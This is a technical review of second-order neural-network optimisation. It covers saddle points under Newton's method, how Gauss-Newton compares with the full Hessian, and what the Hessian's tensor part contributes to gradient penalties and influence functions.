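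Newton's method keeps the signs of the eigenvalues, so saddles can attract it. Rowan (2025), in *Nonlinear Discretizations and Newton's Method*, tested how often this happens in small regression problems. The main example fits 2 sin(4πx) on the interval from 0 to 1. The network has two hidden layers of ten tanh neurons and no output bias, for a total of 140 parameters. Rowan computed the exact Hessian and used the update

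θ_new = θ − 0.05 (H + 0.05 I)⁻¹ g

In 9 of 10 runs, the network ended up outputting zero everywhere, which gives a loss of 1. With Adam, the same network fits the target accurately.

To see why the zero function is a critical point, write the output as Σ wₖhₖ(x), where the hₖ are the activations of the last hidden layer and the wₖ are the output weights. For a target t(x), the slope of the loss with respect to wₖ is

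∫ (f(x) − t(x)) hₖ(x) dx

If all the output weights are zero, then f is zero and the slope is −∫ t hₖ dx. This is zero if hₖ is orthogonal to the target, meaning their product averages to zero over the interval. The slopes for all the earlier weights contain the output weights as factors, so those slopes are zero too. In the run that Rowan plots, nine of the ten activations had become constant and the other resembled sin(πx) plus a constant. All of these are orthogonal to sin(4πx).

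The two parts of the Hessian are simple at such a point. G is zero except in the block for the output weights, whose entries are ∫ hⱼhₖ dx. S is zero except in the entries that link output weights to earlier weights. With the output weights listed first,

H = [[K, E], [Eᵀ, 0]]

where K comes from G and E from S. If E isn't zero, H has a negative eigenvalue and the point is a strict saddle. Since there are only ten output weights, H has at most ten positive and ten negative eigenvalues, and the other 120 or more are zero. This fits the spectrum that Rowan computed, where most eigenvalues are close to zero and the rest are split about evenly between positive and negative.

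The damping was too small to prevent the attraction to the saddle, since adding 0.05 makes a negative eigenvalue positive only if it is above −0.05. Along a direction with curvature −1, each update still reduces the distance from the saddle by about 5%.

Rowan repeated the experiment with other networks and with a differential equation:

| Problem | Network | Runs that ended at zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
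| Fit 2 sin(4πx) | tanh | 9 of 10 |
| Fit 2 sin(4πx) | sine activations | 4 of 5 |
| Fit 2 sin(4πx) | tanh, with sines and cosines of x as inputs | about half |
| Solve u″ + 100 sin(4πx) = 0 | sine activations | 5 of 5 |

Most of the remaining runs with sines and cosines as inputs didn't converge. The loss for the differential equation measures how far the network is from satisfying it. The zero solution is a critical point of this loss if the second derivatives of the features are orthogonal to sin(4πx). Newton's method also found the zero solution for a two-dimensional equation, while Adam solved that equation almost exactly.

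These success rates may not carry over to other targets. Every target is a sine wave that averages to zero, so any constant function is orthogonal to it. A target with a nonzero average would rule out constant features, but networks can also reach the saddle with other features, as the sine networks did with oscillating ones. For the one-dimensional differential equation, Rowan stopped each run once the gradient's length was below 1. It is less certain that those runs ended at an exact critical point, because this criterion is loose and the loss of the zero solution is 2,500.

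Rowan also gives an example with only two parameters, the angles that determine a point on the surface of an elliptical doughnut. The loss is the squared distance from that point to the centre, and it has two minima, two maxima and four saddles. Newton's method converged to all three kinds of stationary point, with no bias towards minima. BFGS and saddle-free Newton, each started from 15 random points, always found a minimum.

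Rowan didn't run Gauss-Newton, but we can calculate what it would do near these points. At a saddle on the outer rim, H is diag(1.6, −0.7) and G is diag(5.2, 0.245). An undamped Gauss-Newton step multiplies the displacement from the saddle by 0.69 in the first angle and by 3.9 in the second, so the method leaves quickly. At a minimum, H is diag(0.37, 0.7) and G is diag(1.2, 0.245). The step now multiplies the displacement in the second angle by −1.9, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. To converge to this minimum, Gauss-Newton needs damping of just over 0.1 or a shorter step.

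From these results, Rowan argues that approximate second-order methods work because they fail to match the true Hessian, and that leaving out negative curvature helps. The experiments support a narrower claim, that an optimiser shouldn't divide by a negative eigenvalue without dropping its sign. Saddle-free Newton, which uses the absolute value of every negative eigenvalue, also found a minimum every time. For the neural networks, Rowan compared Newton's method only with Adam, so those runs don't show whether G is better than |H|.

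### Absolute values and backward steps

Taking absolute values also helped in a larger network. *SASSHA* (2025) describes an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the absolute value of its estimated diagonal entry in the Hessian. When its developers removed the absolute value and trained ResNet-32, an image classifier, the training loss levelled off at a higher value. They found negative eigenvalues in the Hessian at that point and concluded that the run had ended at a saddle.

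That conclusion needs more support, because Sagun and colleagues found that ordinary training runs also end with negative eigenvalues. A small gradient would be better evidence of a saddle. Without the absolute value, a negative entry also makes the optimiser move that parameter uphill, which can spoil training far from any critical point. The test compares diagonal versions of Newton and saddle-free Newton, and it doesn't include a run with the diagonal of G.

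Shea and Schmidt (2024), in *Don't Be So Positive*, keep the signs of the eigenvalues but allow negative step sizes, so the optimiser reverses a Newton-like step that points uphill. They use SR1, which builds its curvature matrix from successive gradients, as BFGS does, but allows negative eigenvalues. In networks with one to three hidden layers, SR1 diverged within a few steps when step sizes had to be positive. When negative step sizes were also allowed, it reached a lower training error than BFGS, and its advantage seemed to grow with depth.

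They then trained networks on 14 small datasets with lower-memory versions of both methods. SR1 with negative steps reached a lower training error than BFGS on all 14. It did better than Adam on nine, tied on one and did worse on four. SR1 with damping ran out of time on three datasets, and negative steps gave a lower error than damping on ten of the other 11.

The results suggest that curvature matrices with negative eigenvalues can be useful, contrary to Rowan's explanation. But reversing a step changes its sign along every eigenvector. Near the saddle of 5x² − y², Newton's step leads to the saddle, and the reversed step doubles the distance from it in both x and y. Moving away along y lowers the function, but moving away along x raises it. The reversed step lowers the function overall only if the point is more than √5 times as far from the saddle in y as in x. Saddle-free Newton avoids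 this problem by choosing the sign separately for each eigenvector.

Shea and Schmidt object that saddle-free Newton loses curvature information, because they consider it equivalent to adding a positive diagonal matrix to the Hessian. That description fits classical trust-region methods, which use a quadratic model of the loss. Dauphin and colleagues instead derive saddle-free Newton from a linear model and use |H| to set the shape of the trust region, which preserves the size of each eigenvalue. The training runs don't settle the disagreement, because none of them used saddle-free Newton. None used Gauss-Newton either, and BFGS isn't a good substitute for it, because the BFGS matrix is positive definite for a different reason.

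### Full Gauss-Newton for language models

Exact Gauss-Newton steps are practical if the batch is small. In *Exact Gauss-Newton Optimization for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Korbit, Adeoye and colleagues solve a system of bm equations for a batch of b examples with m outputs each, instead of a system with one equation per parameter. The solution has one number per output, and multiplying it by Jᵀ gives the damped Gauss-Newton step. In a range of supervised and reinforcement learning tasks, networks trained this way did at least as well on new data as those trained with well-tuned gradient descent or Adam. Solving the equations exactly also worked better than solving them approximately on most of the tasks.

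This approach requires too much computation for a language model, which has thousands of outputs per token. Abreu and colleagues instead run Muon, an optimiser that makes the update to each weight matrix approximately orthogonal, on a linearised copy of the model. They then choose how far to move the real model by testing five step lengths, from the full step down to a quarter of it.

One study trained models with 45 million and 150 million parameters on web text and compared Gauss-Newton with AdamW (Adam with a separate weight penalty), Muon and SOAP. SOAP runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system derived from an approximation of each layer's Gauss-Newton block. To compare steps rather than data, the study used batches so large that increasing them further would barely help. Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps. SOAP needed 292 steps, or 5.4 times as many, and Muon needed about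 16 times as many.

The number of steps is a poor measure of compute, because each Gauss-Newton step contained about 1,800 Muon steps on the linearised model. Muon processed the 240 million tokens of each Gauss-Newton step in batches of about 131,000. Gauss-Newton's advantage also depends on the batch size. When every method had the same 3 billion tokens, Gauss-Newton and SOAP performed about equally up to batches of 4 million tokens. At 120 million, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4.

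A layer-wise version finds a separate Gauss-Newton update for each layer while holding the others fixed, then applies all the updates together. It reached the same target in 78 steps, with batches half as large. That is only 1.4 times as many steps as full Gauss-Newton needed, even though the layer-wise version omits the blocks of G between layers as well as all of S. However, it needed shorter steps to remain stable, as we would expect if interactions between layers matter, because updates that are each right on their own can be too large in combination.

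These runs show that an optimiser can make fast progress on a language model without S in its curvature matrix. They don't show how much faster it would be with S, because Abreu and colleagues didn't train any model with H or |H|. Their GN-prox-linear method, which applies the full loss function to the linearised network, performed about as well as Gauss-Newton. That suggests the higher derivatives of the loss function don't matter much here, but both methods leave out S, so the comparison doesn't test its effect.

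The paper's comparison with ordinary Muon training in the same small batches comes closest to measuring the effect of leaving out S. The Muon run uses the real network at every step, instead of a linearised copy that stays fixed for a whole Gauss-Newton step. The paper treats this run's loss as the best that its Gauss-Newton method could achieve. Any shortfall comes mainly from the network's nonlinearity, because GN-prox-linear showed that the quadratic approximation of the loss function does little harm. But the shortfall includes the effect of all the network's higher derivatives over a long step, and S accounts for only the first of them.

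All the runs also began after a warm-up with AdamW on 5% of the usual amount of training data. S is likely to be largest at the start of training, when the errors are large and systematic. If there is a saddle near the random starting weights, AdamW had already escaped it during the warm-up. Gauss-Newton's success is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves in the earliest phase of training.

### H and G on the same tasks

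Best McKay and colleagues start from random weights and compare H with G. They approximate both matrices the same way, keeping only the larger eigenvalues, and choose each step length by line search. They also test the Jacobian-only matrix JᵀJ/n, which omits both the output Hessian and S. For squared error, this matrix is the same as G.

The tasks are:

- fitting a sum of two sine patterns on a square, with two different loss functions
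- solving the Allen–Cahn equation, a standard test for networks that solve differential equations
- classifying MNIST digits with cross-entropy

| Matrix or optimiser | Regression, fourth-power loss (mean squared error) | Regression, log-cosh loss (mean squared error) | Allen–Cahn (relative error) | MNIST (accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001 | 84.9% |
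| Jacobian-only | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | same as G | 98.1% |
| H, negative eigenvalues set to zero | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 92.4% |
| Muon | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | not reported | 97.4% |
| Adam | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.40 | 97.7% |

In regression, G beat H by a factor of about 100,000. The results are averages over ten random starts, so Gauss-Newton evidently didn't get stuck at a high-loss saddle in any of them. Adam and Muon had 200,000 steps, and the methods that use a curvature matrix had 7,000. On the Allen–Cahn equation, H failed even with twice as many steps as G. Its relative error of 0.99 is about what a network would get by outputting zero everywhere. That resembles Rowan's result, but the zero function satisfies the Allen–Cahn equation and its boundary conditions, and violates only the initial condition. The network could therefore have moved towards zero output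 without being near a saddle.

The regression results don't show that negative curvature is harmful, because neither method used it. H may have done worse partly because its negative eigenvalues were set to zero. As calculated earlier, a method that does this can't leave a saddle along the saddle's descent direction, whereas Gauss-Newton can. Testing |H| on the same tasks would show whether this contributed to the result.

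Best McKay and colleagues give a different explanation, which they call error whitening. For squared error and very small steps, gradient descent changes the prediction errors at a rate proportional to −JJᵀr. If J has singular values 10 and 0.1, the matching components of the error shrink at rates of 100 and 0.01. Gauss-Newton cancels the singular values. If J has full row rank, so that small parameter changes can move the training outputs in any direction, the errors obey

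dr/dτ = −r

where τ is the total step length so far. Every component of the error then decays at the same rate, however the network's parameters affect its outputs. Newton's method lacks this property because S interferes with the cancellation.

They checked this by comparing how the G and H steps would change the outputs. For the fourth-power loss, the cosine between the two changes was 0.24 at a loss of 0.01 and only 0.65 at 0.00001 along the path taken by training with H. Along the path of the Jacobian-only method, it was 0.79 and 0.97 at similar losses. Training with H seems to have led to regions where S remains important even when the loss is low.

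On MNIST the order was reversed, and H did better than G. Gauss-Newton reached about 90% accuracy within roughly ten steps and then got worse. Best McKay and colleagues attribute this to the output Hessian, whose eigenvalues approach zero as the network becomes confident, which makes dividing by them numerically unstable. They suggest that S partly compensates for this in H. The Jacobian-only matrix, which contains neither S nor the output Hessian, had the highest accuracy, so Gauss-Newton's poor result here is not evidence that it needed S to escape saddles.

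### Saddles or poor conditioning

A long plateau in the training curve can mean that the optimiser is near a saddle, or that the loss is poorly conditioned, curving far more sharply in some directions than in others. Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics*, call saddles "the dominant obstacle to reliable convergence" in high-dimensional problems. They add a penalty on negative Hessian eigenvalues to the loss, and in their experiments the modified dynamics reach points without negative curvature, even where gradient descent fails. The method is therefore useful for avoiding saddles, but the experiments don't establish that saddles are the usual cause of slow neural network training.

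The gains from Gauss-Newton suggest that conditioning matters. G can't represent negative curvature, so any improvement over plain gradient descent must come from rescaling the gradient. The error-whitening argument assumes that J has full row rank, which rules out saddles with nonzero error, as shown earlier. Under that assumption, Gauss-Newton's predicted advantage over gradient descent comes entirely from conditioning.

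Conditioning can also explain, without any role for negative curvature, why Adam works so well on Transformers. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) shows Adam doing much better than gradient descent on a Transformer with 200 million parameters. It links the gap to the Hessian, which becomes nearly block-diagonal during training, with blocks that differ strongly from one another. A single learning rate can't suit all the blocks, but Adam gives each parameter its own step size. This kind of scaling works less well on dense Hessians.

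Negative curvature may still matter for Adam. Meterez and colleagues found large negative eigenvalues in the rescaled Hessian, and the spectrum changed little between the middle and the end of training, so these eigenvalues were not limited to the early steps. But a point with negative eigenvalues is not a saddle unless the gradient there is zero. To show that saddles slow training, researchers would also have to find that the gradient is small and that most of the available descent lies along directions of negative curvature.

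The plateaus of 2014 could therefore have come from either saddle points or poor conditioning. Saddle-free Newton lengthens the step in every direction where the curvature is small, whether the loss bends up or down there, so it would also have helped in a narrow valley. A more informative experiment would train the same stalled network with G, with |H|, and with H without its negative eigenvalues, using the same solver and budget, and measure how much of the drop in loss comes from the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. Dauphin and colleagues did not test G, Best McKay and colleagues did not test |H|, and Abreu and colleagues tested neither H nor |H|. On the present evidence, conditioning is the better explanation for the large gains from Gauss-Newton, while the clearest failures at saddles come from methods that keep the sign of the negative eigenvalues.

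## Experiments that switch the tensor part off

A more direct way to test whether S matters is to change only S and keep the network, data and optimiser the same. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi do this in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, for penalties meant to improve accuracy on new images. Other researchers have replaced H with G in influence functions, which estimate how one training example affects a model, and checked the estimates by retraining.

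### Gradient penalties with ReLU and GELU

A gradient penalty adds ρ‖g‖ to the loss, where g is the gradient of the original loss and ρ sets the penalty's strength. It steers training away from steep regions. The derivative of ‖g‖ with respect to the parameters is Hg/‖g‖, so with learning rate η the update is

θ_new = θ − η(g + ρHg/‖g‖)

The update multiplies by H instead of inverting it, so negative eigenvalues cause no numerical trouble. Since Hg = Gg + Sg, S affects every step.

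Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, using either ReLU or GELU activations, and averaged five runs per setting. Without a penalty, both versions of ResNet-50 reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. With the penalty, the GELU networks became more accurate until ρ reached 0.1, while the ReLU networks became less accurate over a similar range.

ReLU and GELU have similar outputs and first derivatives, so their second derivatives are the suspected cause of the difference. In a plain ReLU network, S is zero within each layer, and each block between layers has only one kind of term, which uses only first derivatives of the activations. In a deep GELU network, most of the terms in S contain the second derivative φ″.

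They next varied β, the parameter that gradually turns GELU into ReLU. At ρ = 0.1, accuracy fell as β increased, but β made no difference without the penalty. For large β, the network did worse than with ReLU itself, so for this penalty a few huge entries in S seem to be worse than none. At large β, S is so spiky that its value at one point is a noisy estimate of its values nearby.

### Changing only the second derivative

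The most direct test uses a feature of automatic differentiation software, which lets a programmer specify what the program should return as the derivative of a function. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi made two altered activations this way. Their "augmented ReLU" has the usual output and slope, but the program uses a bell curve as its second derivative:

φ″(x) = (β/√(2π)) e^(−β²x²/2)

The area under GELU's second derivative is 1, which equals the size of the jump in ReLU's slope at zero. The "diminished GELU" keeps GELU's output and slope, but the program treats its second derivative as zero.

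Ordinary training never uses second derivatives, so neither change has any effect when ρ is zero. Any difference under the penalty must therefore come from S. On ImageNet, the results followed the second derivative:

| Activation | Second derivative in the program | Accuracy under the gradient penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | zero | falls as ρ increases |
| Augmented ReLU | bell curve around the kink | better than ReLU, nearly as good as GELU |
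| GELU | the true one | rises until ρ = 0.1 |
| Diminished GELU | zero | poor, similar to ReLU |

This is strong evidence that the part of S containing φ″ matters for gradient penalties. It doesn't show what the rest of S contributes, because the diminished GELU keeps the interactions between layers that come from multiplying weights. Both image classifiers also use batch normalisation, which adds entries to S within a layer whatever the activation. According to a machine-written summary of the conference version of *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, removing all of S from the penalty's update in GELU networks lowered accuracy at every value of ρ.

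The ReLU result may have a more mundane explanation. The program leaves out the jumps in the gradient at ReLU's kinks, so it computes the wrong derivative of the penalty. The bell curve spreads each jump over nearby inputs, where the program can include it.

Results with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) support this reading. SAM evaluates the gradient at a nearby point, θ + ρg/‖g‖, and applies it at θ. To first order that gradient is g + ρHg/‖g‖, so SAM makes nearly the same update as the gradient penalty when ρ is small. But SAM uses the gradient's actual change over a finite step, including the effect of any kinks crossed. In tests with two runs per setting, SAM worked on both ReLU and GELU networks and matched the gradient penalty on the GELU ones. So ReLU networks can benefit from this kind of regularisation if the method doesn't rely on their second derivatives at a single point.

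### Why the gain is not an escape from saddles

The outcome in these experiments is accuracy on new images, and nobody measured whether the networks had been near saddles. In fact, a gradient penalty makes saddles harder to leave. At a small displacement u from a critical point with loss L*, the gradient is about Hu, so the penalised loss is about

L* + ½uᵀHu + ρ‖Hu‖

If H is invertible, the last term grows in proportion to the distance from the critical point, while the middle term grows with the square of that distance. Close enough to the critical point, the last term is larger in magnitude, so every such saddle becomes a local minimum of the penalised loss.

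In the two-weight network with output ab, target 1 and ρ = 0.1, the slope of the loss at (0.05, 0.05) pushes the weights away from the saddle with strength 0.071, but the penalty pulls them back with strength 0.099. This pull comes from S. If we drop S from the penalty's term, the direction becomes −(g + ρGg/‖g‖), which always starts out downhill on the original loss because gᵀGg is never negative.

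In a large network, the Hessian is nearly singular and the gradients are noisy, so the trap may be weak. Still, any accuracy S adds to GELU networks is unlikely to come from helping them leave saddles.

### Penalising the trace of G or of H

A second set of experiments puts curvature into the loss itself. Weight noise, an old regularisation method, adds random noise to the parameters during training. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each parameter, the average loss is approximately

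L(θ) + ½σ² tr(H)

Weight noise therefore acts roughly like a penalty on the Hessian's trace, tr(H). In a 1995 analysis of input noise, Bishop dropped the term equivalent to S because it is zero at the global minimum. Later authors took the same view of weight noise.

Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi tested this by comparing weight noise with penalties on tr(H) and tr(G). The penalty on tr(G) improved accuracy more than the other two throughout, by 1.6 percentage points on ImageNet. Weight noise and the penalty on tr(H) gave little improvement. All three would have behaved alike if S were negligible.

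Unlike tr(G), tr(S) can fall below zero, so an optimiser can lower tr(H) by making tr(S) more negative, without making the network's outputs any less sensitive to its parameters. According to the summary of the conference version, tr(H) became increasingly negative and training became unstable under the penalty on tr(H). With the penalty on tr(G) instead, tr(G) stayed near zero.

The program also estimates the two traces differently. It estimates tr(H) as εᵀHε for a random vector ε, and S adds noise to this estimate even when its trace is zero. In the two-weight network at the origin, G is zero and the estimate is −2ε₁ε₂, which has mean 0 and variance 4. For tr(G), the program draws a label from the network's own predictions and takes the squared length of the resulting gradient. This averages to tr(G) because G equals the Fisher matrix for cross-entropy. Using two random vectors instead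 of one for tr(H) didn't change the results, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

It may seem contradictory that S helps in the update of a gradient penalty but does harm in the loss. The penalty on tr(G) shows how both can be true. To reduce tr(G), an optimiser has to know how the Jacobian changes as the parameters move, and that information is in the network's second derivatives. Write ĝ, Ĝ and Ŝ for the gradient and the two parts of the Hessian when the label is drawn from the network's predictions. If we hold the drawn label fixed, the derivative of ‖ĝ‖² is

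2(Ĝ + Ŝ)ĝ

Ĝ doesn't depend on the label and ĝ averages to zero, so their product Ĝĝ also averages to zero, but Ŝĝ doesn't because both of its factors contain the same random error. On average, the update for a penalty on G therefore comes entirely from Ŝĝ, the product with the tensor part.

We can check this in the two-weight network. The output differs from a drawn target by a random error e with mean 0 and variance 1, so ĝ = e(b, a) and Ŝĝ = e²(a, b). The average of 2Ŝĝ is (2a, 2b), which is the gradient of tr(G) = a² + b². The update uses S to move the parameters toward a smaller Jacobian. A penalty on tr(H) also changes the objective, because negative curvature in S lowers the penalty.

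The benefit of a small tr(G) doesn't depend on S being useful in itself. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2020) already found that penalising the trace of the Fisher matrix improves accuracy when some training labels are wrong. It suggests that the penalty keeps the gradients of mislabelled examples small, so the network learns them more slowly.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates what would happen to a trained model if we removed one training example and trained again. At the trained parameters the average gradient is zero. Removing example i, whose gradient is gᵢ, leaves a small nonzero gradient, and one Newton step leads to the new critical point. The parameters change by about

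(1/n) H⁻¹gᵢ

Multiplying this by the gradient of a prediction gives the change in that prediction. Newton's method moves toward critical points, which is a fault in an optimiser but useful here, because we want to find where the critical point has moved.

The choice of matrix also matters more for an influence function than for an optimiser. A Gauss-Newton optimiser can correct a poor step later because it keeps computing the true gradient. An influence function takes only one step, so an error in the matrix remains in its estimate. In the earlier three-output example with a minimum at the origin, H is diag(1, 3) and G is the identity, so using G instead of H triples the predicted change in the second parameter.

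Researchers nevertheless usually replace H with G plus damping. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls this standard practice and justifies it on the grounds that G has no negative eigenvalues, and *LoRIF* (2026) lists examples going back to 2021. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) shows the problems with using the exact Hessian for a large model. The Hessian of its image-and-text model was strongly indefinite, and the conjugate gradient solver, which assumes a positive definite matrix, kept stopping early. None of the ten most influential examples after 10 iterations were in the top ten after 160. Switching to G removed the negative curvature, but the scores were then close to those from simply comparing gradients. This happens whenever the damping is much larger than most of G's eigenvalues, because the inverse of the damped matrix is then almost a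 multiple of the identity.

Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, measured how much accuracy is lost when the Gauss-Newton part replaces the full Hessian, using networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They estimated how a network's predictions change when the target of a training example changes, a calculation that requires the inverse of the Hessian or its replacement. They then compared these estimates with the changes found by refitting the network from its trained parameters. They scored the agreement with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average change.

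| Data | Loss | Score with H | Score with damped G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friedman #1, synthetic regression | squared error | 0.998 | 0.928 |
| MAGIC, telescope events | logistic | 1.000 | 0.949 |
| HIGGS, particle collisions | logistic | 0.991 | 0.956 |
| MNIST, 2,000 digits | cross-entropy | 0.924 | 0.739 |

All the networks have one hidden layer of tanh units and a penalty on squared weights, which adds 0.01 to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. The damping for G is also 0.01, so the Hessian and the damped G differ only by S, which makes this one of the cleanest tests of what S contributes.

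The error can come from the directions in which H has the least curvature. The smallest eigenvalue of H was about 0.0009 on Friedman #1 and 0.0001 on MAGIC and HIGGS, whereas damped G had none below 0.01. In those directions, S cancels at least 91% of the curvature from the weight penalty on Friedman #1 and about 99% on the other two. Damped G therefore overstates the curvature there by a factor of at least 11 on Friedman #1 and about 100 on MAGIC and HIGGS.

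These scores are for changes in targets, but the result also matters for removing examples. Geertsema and Geertsema prove that, for these losses with a single output, the influence of an example equals the response to its target times its prediction error, up to a sign. This holds with either H or G, so for any one example and prediction, replacing H by G causes the same relative error in the influence as in the response.

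In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested influence functions themselves. They trained tanh networks on 1,617 small images of digits and retrained each one on 100 random halves of the data, 50 times per half. They simplified H in four steps to reduce computation. They first dropped S, then the blocks of G between layers, and then approximated each layer's block in two stages, ending with the popular K-FAC method. They scored each version by how well it ranked the halves by their effect on the model.

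In a network with eight layers, the share of the total drop in score that came from the first step depended on how long they had trained:

| Passes through the data | Share of the drop from replacing H by G |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 71.6% |
| 100 | 19.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.2% |

After 10 passes, replacing H by G caused only 3.5% of the error in the matrix, by Hong and colleagues' measure, but most of the loss in ranking quality. So a small error in the matrix can matter a great deal if it falls in the wrong directions. The percentages are shares of a total, so they don't give the size of the loss. Hong and colleagues also caution that the results for short runs and deep networks are uncertain. After 100 passes, the share rose from 11.7% with one layer to 39.7% with four, then fell to 19.4% with eight.

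Dropping S did little harm after 1,000 passes, but it lowered the score substantially in the fully trained MNIST network. The MNIST network's weight penalty probably explains much of the difference. Hong and colleagues used no penalty, so long training could drive the output gradients, and with them S, towards zero. With a penalty, training stops while the output gradients are still appreciable. The MNIST network gave the correct digit a median probability of only about 0.92 on its own training images, which leaves S large enough to affect the score.
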